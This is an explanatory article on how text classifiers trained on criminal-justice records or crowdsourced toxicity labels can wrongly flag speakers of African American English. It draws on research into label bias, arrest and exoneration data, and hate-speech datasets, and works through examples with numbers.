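# Demographic bias in text classifiers trained on criminal-justice data

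## How a text classifier can come to accuse the wrong people

A text classifier is a program that scores a piece of text for a category, such as "threat", and flags the text when the score passes a threshold. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have already sorted. If the category is a kind of crime, those examples may come from the criminal-justice system, such as messages by people the police arrested, statements from trials that ended in a conviction, chats from police stings, and recordings of prison calls. Some groups appear in these records far more often than others, and groups differ in how they speak and write, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's ordinary speech as a sign of guilt. The result is disparate false accusation, in which innocent members of one group are wrongly flagged at a higher rate than innocent members of another.

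Most research on dialect concerns African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Tests of how classifiers treat AAE mostly use classifiers trained on labels such as "toxic" or "hateful" rather than crime labels. Studies of biased justice records mostly concern risk scores, which predict reoffending from facts such as age and prior arrests, not from text. Whether a given system combines dialect bias with bias from justice records depends on how it learns.

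### Labels, weights and thresholds

A text classifier is trained on a set of texts, each with a label that the classifier learns to reproduce. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) assume that a person has labelled each text by hand and that the label is correct. A developer can also take the labels from existing records, such as whether the writer was later convicted. The learning procedure is the same either way, and it does not check the labels against what happened.

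The textbook's basic classifier, logistic regression, turns each text into features, such as counts of particular words. Every feature has a weight, which is positive if the feature is evidence for the category and negative if it is evidence against. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z).

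Training sets the weights. They start at zero, and after each example the procedure changes every weight by

learning rate × (label − score) × feature value,

where the label is 1 or 0 and the learning rate is a small number that the developer picks. Jurafsky and Martin work through one such step with a favourable film review that contains three positive words and two negative ones. The first score is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the new weights are 0.15 for positive words and 0.10 for negative words. After one example, then, the classifier counts negative words as evidence of a *favourable* review, because they happened to stand in one. Hostile reviews full of negative words would later push that weight below zero.

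With dialect, the later correction may never happen. Suppose that AAE speakers wrote most of the texts labeled "threat" and few of the harmless ones. Each AAE threat raises the weight of AAE grammar along with the weight of the threatening words, and there are too few harmless AAE messages to lower the grammar's weight again. In an invented example, a grammatical form occurs in 6% of the "threat" texts and 2% of the others. If it is the only feature, its weight settles at the logarithm of the odds ratio, ln[(0.06/0.94)/(0.02/0.98)], or about 1.14. Adding 1.14 to the total of a message that would otherwise score 0.30 raises the score to 0.57. In a classifier with thousands of overlapping features, the weight would differ but would usually still be positive.

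This can happen even if nobody chooses dialect as an input. Recent systems learn their own features from the text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, and anything that helps reproduce the labels can become a feature.

Somebody has to set a threshold to turn the score into a flag. In Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page about spam filters, one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. The page advises against 0.5 when the category is rare or one kind of mistake is worse than the other, and both conditions hold for accusations of crime. Raising the threshold generally reduces wrongful flags but misses more real cases.

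### African American English

Linguists describe AAE as a rule-governed variety of English. Some sources call it African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL). In *African American English*, the linguist Lisa Green presents it as a system of sounds, word forms, sentence structure and meaning, and rejects the labels "slang" and "broken English". Linguists usually compare it with Standard American English (SAE), the variety used in schools, courts and most published text. The four features below come from two reference works, APiCS Online's *African American English* and *AAL Linguistic Patterns* from the University of Oregon's ORAAL.

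| Feature | AAE | SAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | Sue be singing | Sue usually sings |
| Absent *is* or *are* | He nice | He is nice |
| Absent possessive *-s* | Sue book | Sue's book |
| Multiple negation | I don't never have no problems | I don't ever have any problems |

Each feature follows grammatical rules. Speakers can leave out *is* and *are* but not *am*, so "I coming over" is ungrammatical in both AAE and SAE. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, add that speakers omit the verb only in the present tense and only where SAE would allow a contraction. Habitual *be* marks something that recurs. In an example from APiCS Online, "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical, but the same sentence about one particular pool is not, because a pool that never moves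 cannot be there from time to time. A reader who takes *be* for a careless *is* will misread a remark about habit as one about the present moment.

Not all Black Americans speak AAE, and some people who are not Black do. ORAAL's *What is African American Language?* describes a continuum on which few speakers use every feature. Other dialects share some of these features. Multiple negation is common in many of them, but among American varieties only AAE seems to drop *is* (as opposed to *are*). A classifier that penalises AAE will therefore miss some Black writers and penalise some who are not Black, so the gap in its results between dialects will not equal the gap between races.

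### From record to accusation

Five things have to happen before an innocent person's message turns into an accusation, and bias can enter at each of them.

A training set of justice records holds the words of people whom police, prosecutors or prison staff paid attention to, and that attention is uneven. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), a theoretical analysis of algorithms that learn from biased decisions, concludes that whether an algorithm inherits the bias depends on the form of the bias and on how the algorithm learns. If police search one group on weaker suspicion, for example, more of those searches will find nothing. Including these fruitless searches in the training set adds innocent examples from that group, which lower the risk the classifier learns to assign to it. This correction is lost if the set keeps only the searches that found something.

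Police and courts record arrests, charges and verdicts, not offending itself. A developer who uses one of these as a training label is therefore using a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for an unrecorded one. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls such outcomes "imperfect proxies for the underlying criminal act" and regards errors in them as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Its argument concerns risk scores, but it also applies to text classifiers, because labels serve the same purpose in both.

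Next, the training procedure finds features that correlate with the label. Some reflect the behaviour of interest. Others are spurious, meaning that the correlation holds in the training data but does not reflect that behaviour. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives dialect markers as an example of what text classifiers exploit, and studies three ways in which spurious correlations arise. The first is confounding, where a third factor drives both the feature and the label. For instance, living in a heavily policed neighbourhood can shape both how people talk and how often they are arrested. The second is selection, where the feature and the label together affect which texts enter the data. In the third, the label produces the feature, as when a conviction sends a person to prison and they then use prison vocabulary in their calls. More data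 does not necessarily help. *UNMASK* (2026) cites earlier work in which systematic labelling bias made spurious correlations more pronounced as datasets grew.

A classifier could pick up on AAE grammar, since some language models can identify it when asked. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) asked three configurations of commercial language models to find five grammatical features in 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, reached an F1 of 0.91. F1 combines the share of features found with the share of findings that were right, and a perfect score is 1. The experiment did not test whether a model would rely on these features when scoring text for "threat".

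Whoever runs the system then sets the score threshold for flagging a message, often based partly on how many flags the staff can read. A small change to the threshold can affect groups very unevenly. If one group's innocent messages cluster just below the threshold because dialect has raised their scores, lowering it slightly will flag many of them and few messages from anyone else.

Last, an investigator decides what to do with the flag. They may read the message in context and drop the matter, or treat the score as grounds for a search, a punishment or a new entry in the records, which can later serve as training data. Human review protects AAE speakers only as far as the reviewer understands AAE, and even language professionals may not understand it well. De Timmerman and colleagues point to research on court reporters, whose transcripts of AAE speech were far less accurate than their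 certification requires.

### What a low error rate means when threats are rare

Three quantities describe how often flags go wrong. The base rate is the share of all texts or people that truly belong to the harmful category. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of *innocent* texts or people that the classifier flags; Google also calls it the rate of false alarms. Precision is the share of *flagged* texts or people that are truly what the flag says. In symbols, with TP for correct flags, FP for wrongful flags and TN for innocent texts left alone,

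FPR = FP / (FP + TN), and precision = TP / (TP + FP).

For example, two groups might each send 100,000 messages, 100 of which are real threats, so the base rate is 0.1% in both. The classifier catches 80 of the 100 threats in each group. The only difference is the FPR, which is 1% in group A and 2% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent messages | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 2% |
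| Wrongful flags | 999 | 1,998 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 80 |
| Precision | 80 / 1,079 = 7.4% | 80 / 2,078 = 3.8% |

Even in group A, more than nine in ten flags are wrong, although the classifier flags only 1% of innocent messages. Innocent messages outnumber threats by 999 to 1, so that 1% is far more messages than the 80% of threats the classifier catches. In group B, an investigator would read about 26 flagged messages for each real threat, compared with 13 or 14 in group A.

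Accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier sorts correctly, hides most of this. It is 99.0% for group A and 98.0% for group B, which seems like a small difference. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the same problem with a company looking for the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A program that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate but would find none of them.

The rates above are per message, and people send many messages. If errors were random, an innocent person who sent 50 messages would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful flag at an FPR of 1%, and a 64% chance at 2%. But errors caused by dialect tend to affect the same speakers repeatedly, because people use similar grammar from one message to the next. Fewer people would therefore be flagged than these figures suggest, and some of them would be flagged many times.

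### Wrong labels, unrepresentative examples and different base rates

A gap like the one between groups A and B can have several origins, which call for different remedies.

The labels may be wrong. Label bias is error in the labels that is more common, or runs in a different direction, for one group than for another. In policing, as *Bias In, Bias Out?* puts it, label bias would mean officers who fabricate evidence against African Americans or ignore evidence against whites. *How to be fair?* (2024) models it as a process that changes some labels with a probability that depends on the person's group and true label, and proves that the recorded probability of guilt is then a linear function of the true one. If *p* is the true probability, *u* the share of innocent cases that the records mark guilty and *m* the share of guilty cases that they mark innocent, then

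recorded probability = (1 − m)p + u(1 − p).

With *p* at 1%, *m* at zero and *u* at 2%, the recorded probability is about 3%. A classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would rate the group as three times as dangerous as it is. Testing it against the same records would not reveal the error.

The training texts may also be labelled correctly but leave out much of what a group ordinarily says. African American English (AAE) is scarce even in the general text from which language models learn. Mojarad and Tang report an estimate that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in open collections, and common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream English. Scarcity alone can produce unequal errors. In 2017 Blodgett and O'Connor, in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, tested programs that identify the language of a tweet. One popular program classified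 a tweet beginning "he woke", which omits *is* as AAE often does, as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. Twitter's own identifier recognised 73.7% of very short tweets as English when their wording was typical of white neighbourhoods, and 54.0% when it was typical of Black ones. Those tools are old, the gap mostly closed in longer tweets, and mistaking English for Danish does not accuse anyone of a crime. The result is relevant only to the learning step, but it shows that unequal errors can arise there without any crime labels.

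The remaining possibility is a real difference in base rates, whatever its social causes. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023), which discusses risk scores for defendants, notes that a single cut-off between "high" and "low" risk gives unequal error rates whenever base rates differ. In its extreme case, a threshold of 50% produces an FPR of 100% in one group and 0% in the other. This can happen even with correct labels and complete data. If a score gives everyone in one group 0.51 and everyone in the other 0.49, it flags every innocent member of the first group and nobody in the second. Base rates also affect precision, so two groups can have equal FPRs and quite different precision. If group A had sent 200 real threats instead of 100, with the same FPR and the same share caught, its precision would have been 13.8%.

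Developers often cannot tell these origins apart using the training data alone. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) reports experiments with programs that search for unusual cases in data, not with text classifiers. When the researchers removed some of one group's positive cases, which lowered that group's apparent base rate, the unfair results looked much the same as when they gave the groups truly different base rates. Misidentifying the problem matters because an adjustment made for one problem can leave another in place. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes classifiers that were adjusted for fairness but still discriminated because the adjustment had ignored an unrepresentative sample. To identify the problem, developers need evidence from outside the training set, such as having people who know the dialect reread the labelled texts, or a measure of offending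 that does not depend on the police.

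## Arrests and convictions as training labels

Some measures of offending do not depend on the police. In national surveys, people report whether they have been robbed or attacked, and in a few long-running studies, young people report which crimes they have committed. Compared with these measures, arrests and convictions are an incomplete record of behaviour, and the gaps vary by offence and place. Nearly all the research on this concerns risk scores built on tabular data, not text. It is therefore evidence about how behaviour is turned into training labels, but not about whether a classifier then learns to associate a dialect with those labels.

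### How a record departs from behaviour

Most offences leave no record of who committed them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a US victim survey estimate that police heard about only two in five violent victimisations in 2019. Among the offences known to police in the 16 states the paper covers, arrests followed 58% of murders, about half of assaults, and 24% of both rapes and robberies. In a training set built on arrests, offenders who were not arrested are either missing or labelled as harmless.

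Courts also convict innocent people. The National Registry of Exonerations, an archive run by three American universities, lists people whom US courts convicted and later cleared. *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States 2022* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2022) analysed its first 3,200 cases, which go back to 1989. Black people made up 53% of those exonerated but 13.6% of the US population. Judging from these cases, innocent Black Americans are seven times as likely as innocent white Americans to be convicted of a serious crime. In 2024, 87 of 147 exonerated people (59%) were Black (National Registry of Exonerations, *2024 Annual Report*, 2025). By April 2026, the Registry had counted 97 exonerations for 2025, including 31 for crimes that never happened (Levy, *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor*, 2026).

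The sevenfold figure is easy to misapply because it is a rate per head of population, whereas a developer who trains on convictions needs to know what share of the "guilty" labels are wrong. Gross and colleagues estimate that Black people convicted of murder are about 80% more likely to be innocent than other people convicted of murder. They also estimate that a Black prisoner serving time for sexual assault is more than three times as likely to be innocent as a white prisoner serving time for the same crime.

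Even these ratios may not hold in a new dataset. Most of the gap in rape cases came from white victims misidentifying Black strangers, which DNA testing before trial has nearly ended. The Registry had recorded only two such exonerations for convictions from the preceding 12 years. The pattern also varies by crime. White people made up 60% of those exonerated of child sex abuse and 79% of those exonerated of white-collar crime, the only major category in which Black people were not over-represented.

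Exonerations are also a proxy for wrongful convictions, since they count only the mistakes that somebody found. *Wrongful incarceration & criminal justice reform in Tennessee* (Tennessee Innocence Project, 2026) attributes the state's low total of 41 exonerations to a lack of lawyers looking for errors. Exonerations come 11.6 years after conviction on average, so a classifier trained on recent convictions will learn from wrongful convictions that nobody has yet overturned.

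Some people enter the data only because the police were paying attention to them. Hardly anyone reports a drug sale, so officers choose whom to pursue. Gross and colleagues note that police stop, search and arrest Black people several times more often than white people, although the two groups use illegal drugs at similar rates. Each resulting label may be accurate, in that the person did have drugs. The distortion comes from the white users who had the same drugs but never encountered the police. Police gang databases can even list people who have not been charged with a crime.

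Heavy policing also produces false labels. In Harris County, Texas, people pleaded guilty to drug possession before a laboratory had tested the substance, and 157 of them were later cleared. Black people made up 62% of those cleared and 20% of the county's residents. In Chicago, a police sergeant and fellow officers planted drugs and weapons on people, which led to more than 200 false convictions. Taken at face value, the record of a false conviction looks the same as the record of a sound one.

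### A worked example of unequal arrests

Suppose two groups of 10,000 people offend at the same rate, 10%. Police arrest half of the offenders in the heavily policed group, a quarter of those in the lightly policed group, and no innocent people.

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Offenders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders arrested | 500 | 250 |
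| Share labelled "offender" | 5% | 2.5% |

*How to be fair?* gives a formula for label bias, and this is the case where *u* is zero and *m*, the share of guilty cases that the records miss, is 50% in one group and 75% in the other. A model that fits the labels perfectly will give the groups scores of 5% and 2.5%, and so rate the heavily policed group as twice as risky. This error arises because the records miss a larger share of offenders in one group than in the other. If police caught half of all offenders in both groups, every score would be half the true risk, but the two groups would have equal scores.

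Withholding group membership from the model does not solve the problem if a dialect marker correlates with it. Suppose 60% of the heavily policed group and 10% of the lightly policed group use a certain grammatical form, and that within each group the form is unrelated to offending. Of the 7,000 people who use it, 325 (4.6%) have been arrested, compared with 425 (3.3%) of the 13,000 who do not. A model given only this form will rate its users as 42% riskier than everyone else, although the true offending rate is 10% for both.

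A threshold of 4% would then flag everyone who uses the form. It would wrongly flag 60% of the innocent people in the heavily policed group and 10% (900 people) of those in the lightly policed group.

A single marker reproduces only part of the error, but real texts contain many markers. With three markers, each as common as the first and occurring independently within each group, the model would give a score of 5.0% to a person who uses all three and 2.7% to a person who uses none. This difference is close to the full twofold gap, even though the model was given no group labels.

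### How arrest rates differ by race and offence

The twofold gap is realistic for drug crimes. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so (Brookings Institution analysis, cited in Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020, *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*).

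The pattern is different for violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) used an FBI database of offences known to the police, whether or not an arrest followed. They analysed about 3.5 million incidents from 2007 to 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as either Black or white. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest and the average gap in that share between Black and white offenders, compared state by state.

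| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

Arrest rates are no higher for Black offenders than for white offenders in any of the five crimes, and for robbery the white rate is almost double. If over-policing worked the same way for every crime, the Black rates would be higher. Black people were 41% of the offenders in this data but, by these rates, about 34% of those arrested.

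Geography explains much of the gap. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Police treated Black and white offenders about equally within each city. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowers the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit has a similar effect in Michigan.

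Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for why places with more Black offenders have lower arrest rates. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot separate the two, and differences in how police departments record crime could also contribute.

The researchers also tried to isolate the role of race with a regression that controlled for the weapon, the victim's injuries, the relationship between victim and offender, and other details. White offenders still had slightly higher odds of arrest for assault and about 27% higher odds for robbery, with no clear difference for murder or rape. But the estimate for race changed in size, and sometimes in sign, when some kinds of incident were given more weight than others. With Black victims, for instance, white offenders appeared less likely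 to face arrest for rape or simple assault. The researchers concluded that no single number can describe the effect of race on arrest, which also counts against earlier studies that reported one.

A developer therefore cannot assume that arrest labels always exaggerate the danger from Black people. Fogliato and colleagues expect a risk score trained on Tennessee's arrests to *underestimate* reoffending among the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis. One can infer that a text classifier trained on assault arrests might treat a way of speaking typical of Memphis as a sign of safety. The data are also limited because they omit unreported crimes and count every arrested person as the true offender.

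### The case for trusting arrests for serious violence

Some criminologists regard arrests for violent crime as close to racially unbiased. Fogliato and colleagues set out the argument, which they associate mainly with a 2018 paper by Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein. In the national victim survey, the racial make-up of the attackers victims describe roughly matches that of the people police arrest. Earlier studies of incidents known to the police also found lower arrest rates for Black offenders. Officers also have much less discretion over a stabbing than over a traffic stop.

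The match with the victim survey is the strongest part of this argument because the survey does not rely on police records. The match makes it hard to argue that biased arrests explain most of the over-representation of Black people in national figures for violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues accept that it suggests similar *average* chances of arrest for Black and white offenders, but object that equal averages can hide large differences between places and types of case, as in Memphis and Nashville. They also cite a study of crimes that Black and white people committed together, which found that the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Comparing people who took part in the same crime removes many of the differences between cases that can bias a regression.

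On balance, the argument is a good reason to prefer arrests for violence over arrests for drugs as a training label. It is less reassuring about dialect, because ways of speaking and arrest rates both vary from city to city, so errors could follow local speech even if the labels were balanced between races nationally. The argument also covers only how many guilty people the police catch, not how many innocent people the courts convict, and the Registry's murder figures suggest that conviction labels could still be wrong more often for Black defendants.

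### How little label bias overturns a fairness test

Developers usually check a risk score for racial bias by comparing its predictions with later arrests. Fogliato and colleagues (2020) ask how many unrecorded offences it would take to change the result. They call someone who reoffends without being caught a "hidden recidivist" and write α for the share of hidden recidivists in a group. For simplicity, they assume that police make no false arrests and that the records of Black defendants are complete, so α is in effect the extra reoffending that goes unseen among white defendants.

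This method is a sensitivity analysis that calculates, for each value of α, the most extreme results the data allow. It does not estimate α or identify the hidden recidivists.

Using arrests as labels can distort a score's false positive rate (FPR), because some people reoffend without being arrested. Suppose a score rated 230 of 1,000 people with no new arrest as high risk, an apparent FPR of 23%, but 100 of the 1,000 did reoffend. If the score had rated all 100 as high risk, it wrongly flagged only 130 of the 900 people who did not reoffend, and the true FPR is 14.4%. If it had rated all 100 as low risk, the true FPR is 230 out of 900, or 25.6%. Arrest records alone cannot show which figure is closer to the true rate.

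The researchers applied the method to two datasets. One covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and their scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool at the centre of a long dispute over racial bias. The other covers people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts between 2004 and 2006. For the Pennsylvania data, the researchers built their own score and tested it on 55,031 people.

They mainly tested for calibration, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of race. Measured by arrests, COMPAS was calibrated. With an α of 4%, it could be miscalibrated, depending on the hidden recidivists' scores, and with an α of 7% it would be miscalibrated whatever their scores. Measured by arrests, the Pennsylvania score overestimated the risk of white offenders, but an α of 3% could be enough to make it calibrated. With an α above 13%, it might be underestimating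 their risk.

A second test of calibration compares the groups at each score level separately, and its result was even easier to overturn. For COMPAS, 20 hidden recidivists were enough if they all scored 8 out of 10. When the researchers ruled out such a concentration, it took 30. For Pennsylvania, 1,001 hidden recidivists among 31,607 white offenders would remove the apparent bias. That would mean 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

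The researchers also tried an α of 12% in the COMPAS data, which makes the true reoffending rate of white defendants equal to the recorded rate of Black defendants. If different base rates fully explained the unequal errors, making the rates equal should shrink the gaps. The gaps grew for most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists.

These results show which possibilities are consistent with the records, but not how likely they are. The paper acknowledges that its most extreme arrangements may seem improbable. It also assumes the direction of the bias, with more hidden reoffending among white people. That is plausible for drug crimes, but the 2021 study of violent crime found that police were less likely to arrest Black offenders than white offenders for robbery and assault. The direction of a correction should therefore depend on the mix of offences behind the labels.

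Neither dataset contains text, but the FPR calculation uses only counts of flags and labels, so it would apply equally to a text classifier tested against arrests. A developer who reports equal FPRs for two dialects could use it to work out how many missing or hidden cases would make them unequal.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Label bias affects feature selection as well as testing. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that when the label is a proxy, adding a feature can improve predictions of the proxy but worsen predictions of the real outcome. Developers run this risk when they give a model every available feature, as they often do, assuming that useless ones won't affect its predictions.

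The main example is the neighbourhood where a person lives. Two people might each have two past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area and the other in a lightly policed one. If, to use invented numbers, half of all offences lead to arrest in the first area and a quarter in the second, two arrests suggest about four past offences for the first person and about eight for the second.

People's behaviour also tends to drift towards the average. If the average is six offences and each person moves halfway towards it, the person from the heavily policed area will commit five more offences and the other seven. But the first person's expected number of new arrests is 2.5, and the second's is 1.75. A model trained to predict new arrests will therefore rate the person who offends less as more dangerous if it is given the neighbourhood. If it is given only past arrests, it will rate them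 equally, which is also wrong but less so.

The theorem behind the example compares two ideal predictors of the proxy label, one using the existing features *X* and the other using *X* plus a new feature *Z*. If, among people with the same *X*, the predictions that use *Z* have zero or negative correlation with the true outcome, leaving *Z* out gives equal or lower average squared error in predicting that outcome. The error is strictly lower if *Z* was affecting the predictions at all. In the simplest case, the correlation condition holds when *Z* is linked to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other.

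The paper proves that adding a feature does no harm, and generally helps, if the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features. In the neighbourhood example, the extra feature is also worth including if living in a heavily policed area is strongly enough linked to offending itself.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The data on new arrests were real, but true offending was unrecorded, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The simpler model performed better when they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those from heavily policed districts offended less. The fuller model performed better when they assumed that those people offended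 sufficiently more. The experiment does not show which assumption is right.

Health care offers better evidence because the true outcome is easier to observe. In one study, researchers used a synthetic copy of real patient data to train models that predicted medical costs as a proxy for medical need. A model with 128 features identified more of the sickest patients than one with 150, which added past costs and demographic details. The smaller model also selected more Black patients, who tend to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients.

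The paper does not analyse text, so extending its result from neighbourhood to dialect is an inference. Let *X* be what a message says, *Z* its dialect, the proxy an arrest or conviction, and the truth whether the writer posed a threat. Under the theorem, it is better to leave dialect out if two conditions hold. First, dialect must help predict the label among messages that say the same thing, which a developer can check in the training data. Second, dialect must not help predict real threats among those same messages. Arrest records cannot establish this, but it is plausible, because dropping *is* from a sentence has no obvious bearing on whether somebody means harm. Among these messages, dialect does not need to be correlated with the truth in the opposite direction from the proxy, as neighbourhood is, because zero correlation with the truth is enough.

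The second condition could still fail if real threats were more common among speakers of one dialect, for whatever social reason, and the content of the message did not fully reflect this. Dialect would then help predict real threats, so dropping it might make the classifier less accurate and would have to be justified on grounds of fairness. Dialect can also change what a sentence means, as habitual *be* does, so a classifier needs some knowledge of the dialect to interpret the content.

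Dialect is also harder to remove in practice than neighbourhood, which a developer can delete as a single column in a table. It is spread across grammar, spelling and vocabulary, and the three-marker example suggests that a classifier that loses one form can recover most of the same signal from the others.

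## Hate-speech and toxicity classifiers

Researchers have measured the link between dialect and wrongful flags most thoroughly in classifiers that search social media for hateful, abusive or "toxic" posts. Paid annotators, not courts, police or prisons, label the posts used to train these classifiers. The evidence therefore covers how a classifier picks up dialect bias from its labels and how that bias leads to wrongful flags, but not how errors arise in criminal-justice records.

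### The first measurements

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets that many developers used to train classifiers. A group led by Thomas Davidson published the first in 2017. It contains 24,783 tweets, collected by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary. At least three crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, from a group led by Antigoni-Maria Founta, contains about 100,000 tweets. Five crowdworkers labeled each of these as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

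Neither dataset records the writers' dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor had trained on about 60 million tweets with known locations. The model learned which words are typical of neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. It uses a tweet's words to estimate the probability that the tweet is in AAE or in "white-aligned" English. The estimates contain errors and depend more on vocabulary than on grammar.

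The probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with the most serious labels were weaker, at 0.14 for "hateful" and −0.06 for "hate speech". To check whether one word was responsible, the researchers recalculated the correlations repeatedly, each time leaving out the tweets that contained a particular word. All the correlations held up except the one with "hateful", which fell to 0.05 without tweets containing the n-word in its "-a" spelling, which many Black speakers use without hostility.

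Sap and colleagues then trained a small neural network on each dataset and calculated its false positive rate (FPR) for each label on tweets held out of training.

| Training data and label | FPR, AAE tweets | FPR, white-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson, "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta, "hateful" | 1.7% | 0.8% |

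The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset was nevertheless more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). It misclassified only 5.7% of AAE tweets, but it wrongly marked as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had labeled something else. Those tweets can therefore have been at most about 12% of all the AAE tweets (0.057 / 0.463), which means that annotators had labeled at least about 88% offensive. Because there were so few harmless AAE tweets, the classifier had few examples that could have lowered the weight of AAE wording, and misclassifying many of them added little to its overall error rate.

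These rates are measured against the crowdworkers' labels, so they don't count harmless AAE tweets that both the crowdworkers and the classifier mislabeled as offensive. The true rate of wrongful flags could be even higher.

The gap also appeared in tweets from other sources. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In tweets from 4,132 survey participants who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for Black writers and 13.5% for white writers. One would expect a smaller gap by race than by dialect if many Black people tweet in SAE. But nobody had labelled these tweets, so the comparison assumes that the groups' tweets are equally toxic on average. Sap and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that testing it would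 take a deep understanding of each community's norms about profanity.

They also tested Perspective, a public toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless. This pair is not typical of tweets in general. Among 100,000 random tweets, the correlation between AAE and Perspective's score was only 0.06.

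### What annotators do when they know the dialect

The correlations alone do not show that the labels were wrong, since the AAE tweets in these datasets might really have been more offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which new crowdworkers labelled 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group saw only the tweet, a second saw the tweet and its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. For each tweet, five workers in each group answered whether it offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

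| What workers saw | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information clearly reduced the answers to the first question. For personal offence, only the author's race had a statistically significant effect.

The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so the difference must come from how people read them. This is good evidence that some of the original labels depended on what annotators knew about the writer, but it does not show which answers were right. The extra instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so the workers received advice as well as information. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.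 The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment does not show how much the FPR gap would have shrunk.

### Does the gap only reflect different words?

One possible objection is that AAE tweets contain more swear words and slurs, so a classifier for offensive language should flag them. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) partly tested this in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained a logistic regression on each of five datasets, with single words and short phrases as features. They then ran these classifiers on tweets by people who mostly used either Black-aligned or white-aligned language, according to the dialect model that Sap and colleagues used. The table shows how often each classifier assigned a tweet to each harmful or unwanted class.

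| Dataset | Annotators | Class | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Researchers | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| | | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Activists | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| | | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| | | Racism and sexism | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Davidson | Crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
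| Golbeck | Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Crowdworkers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| | | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

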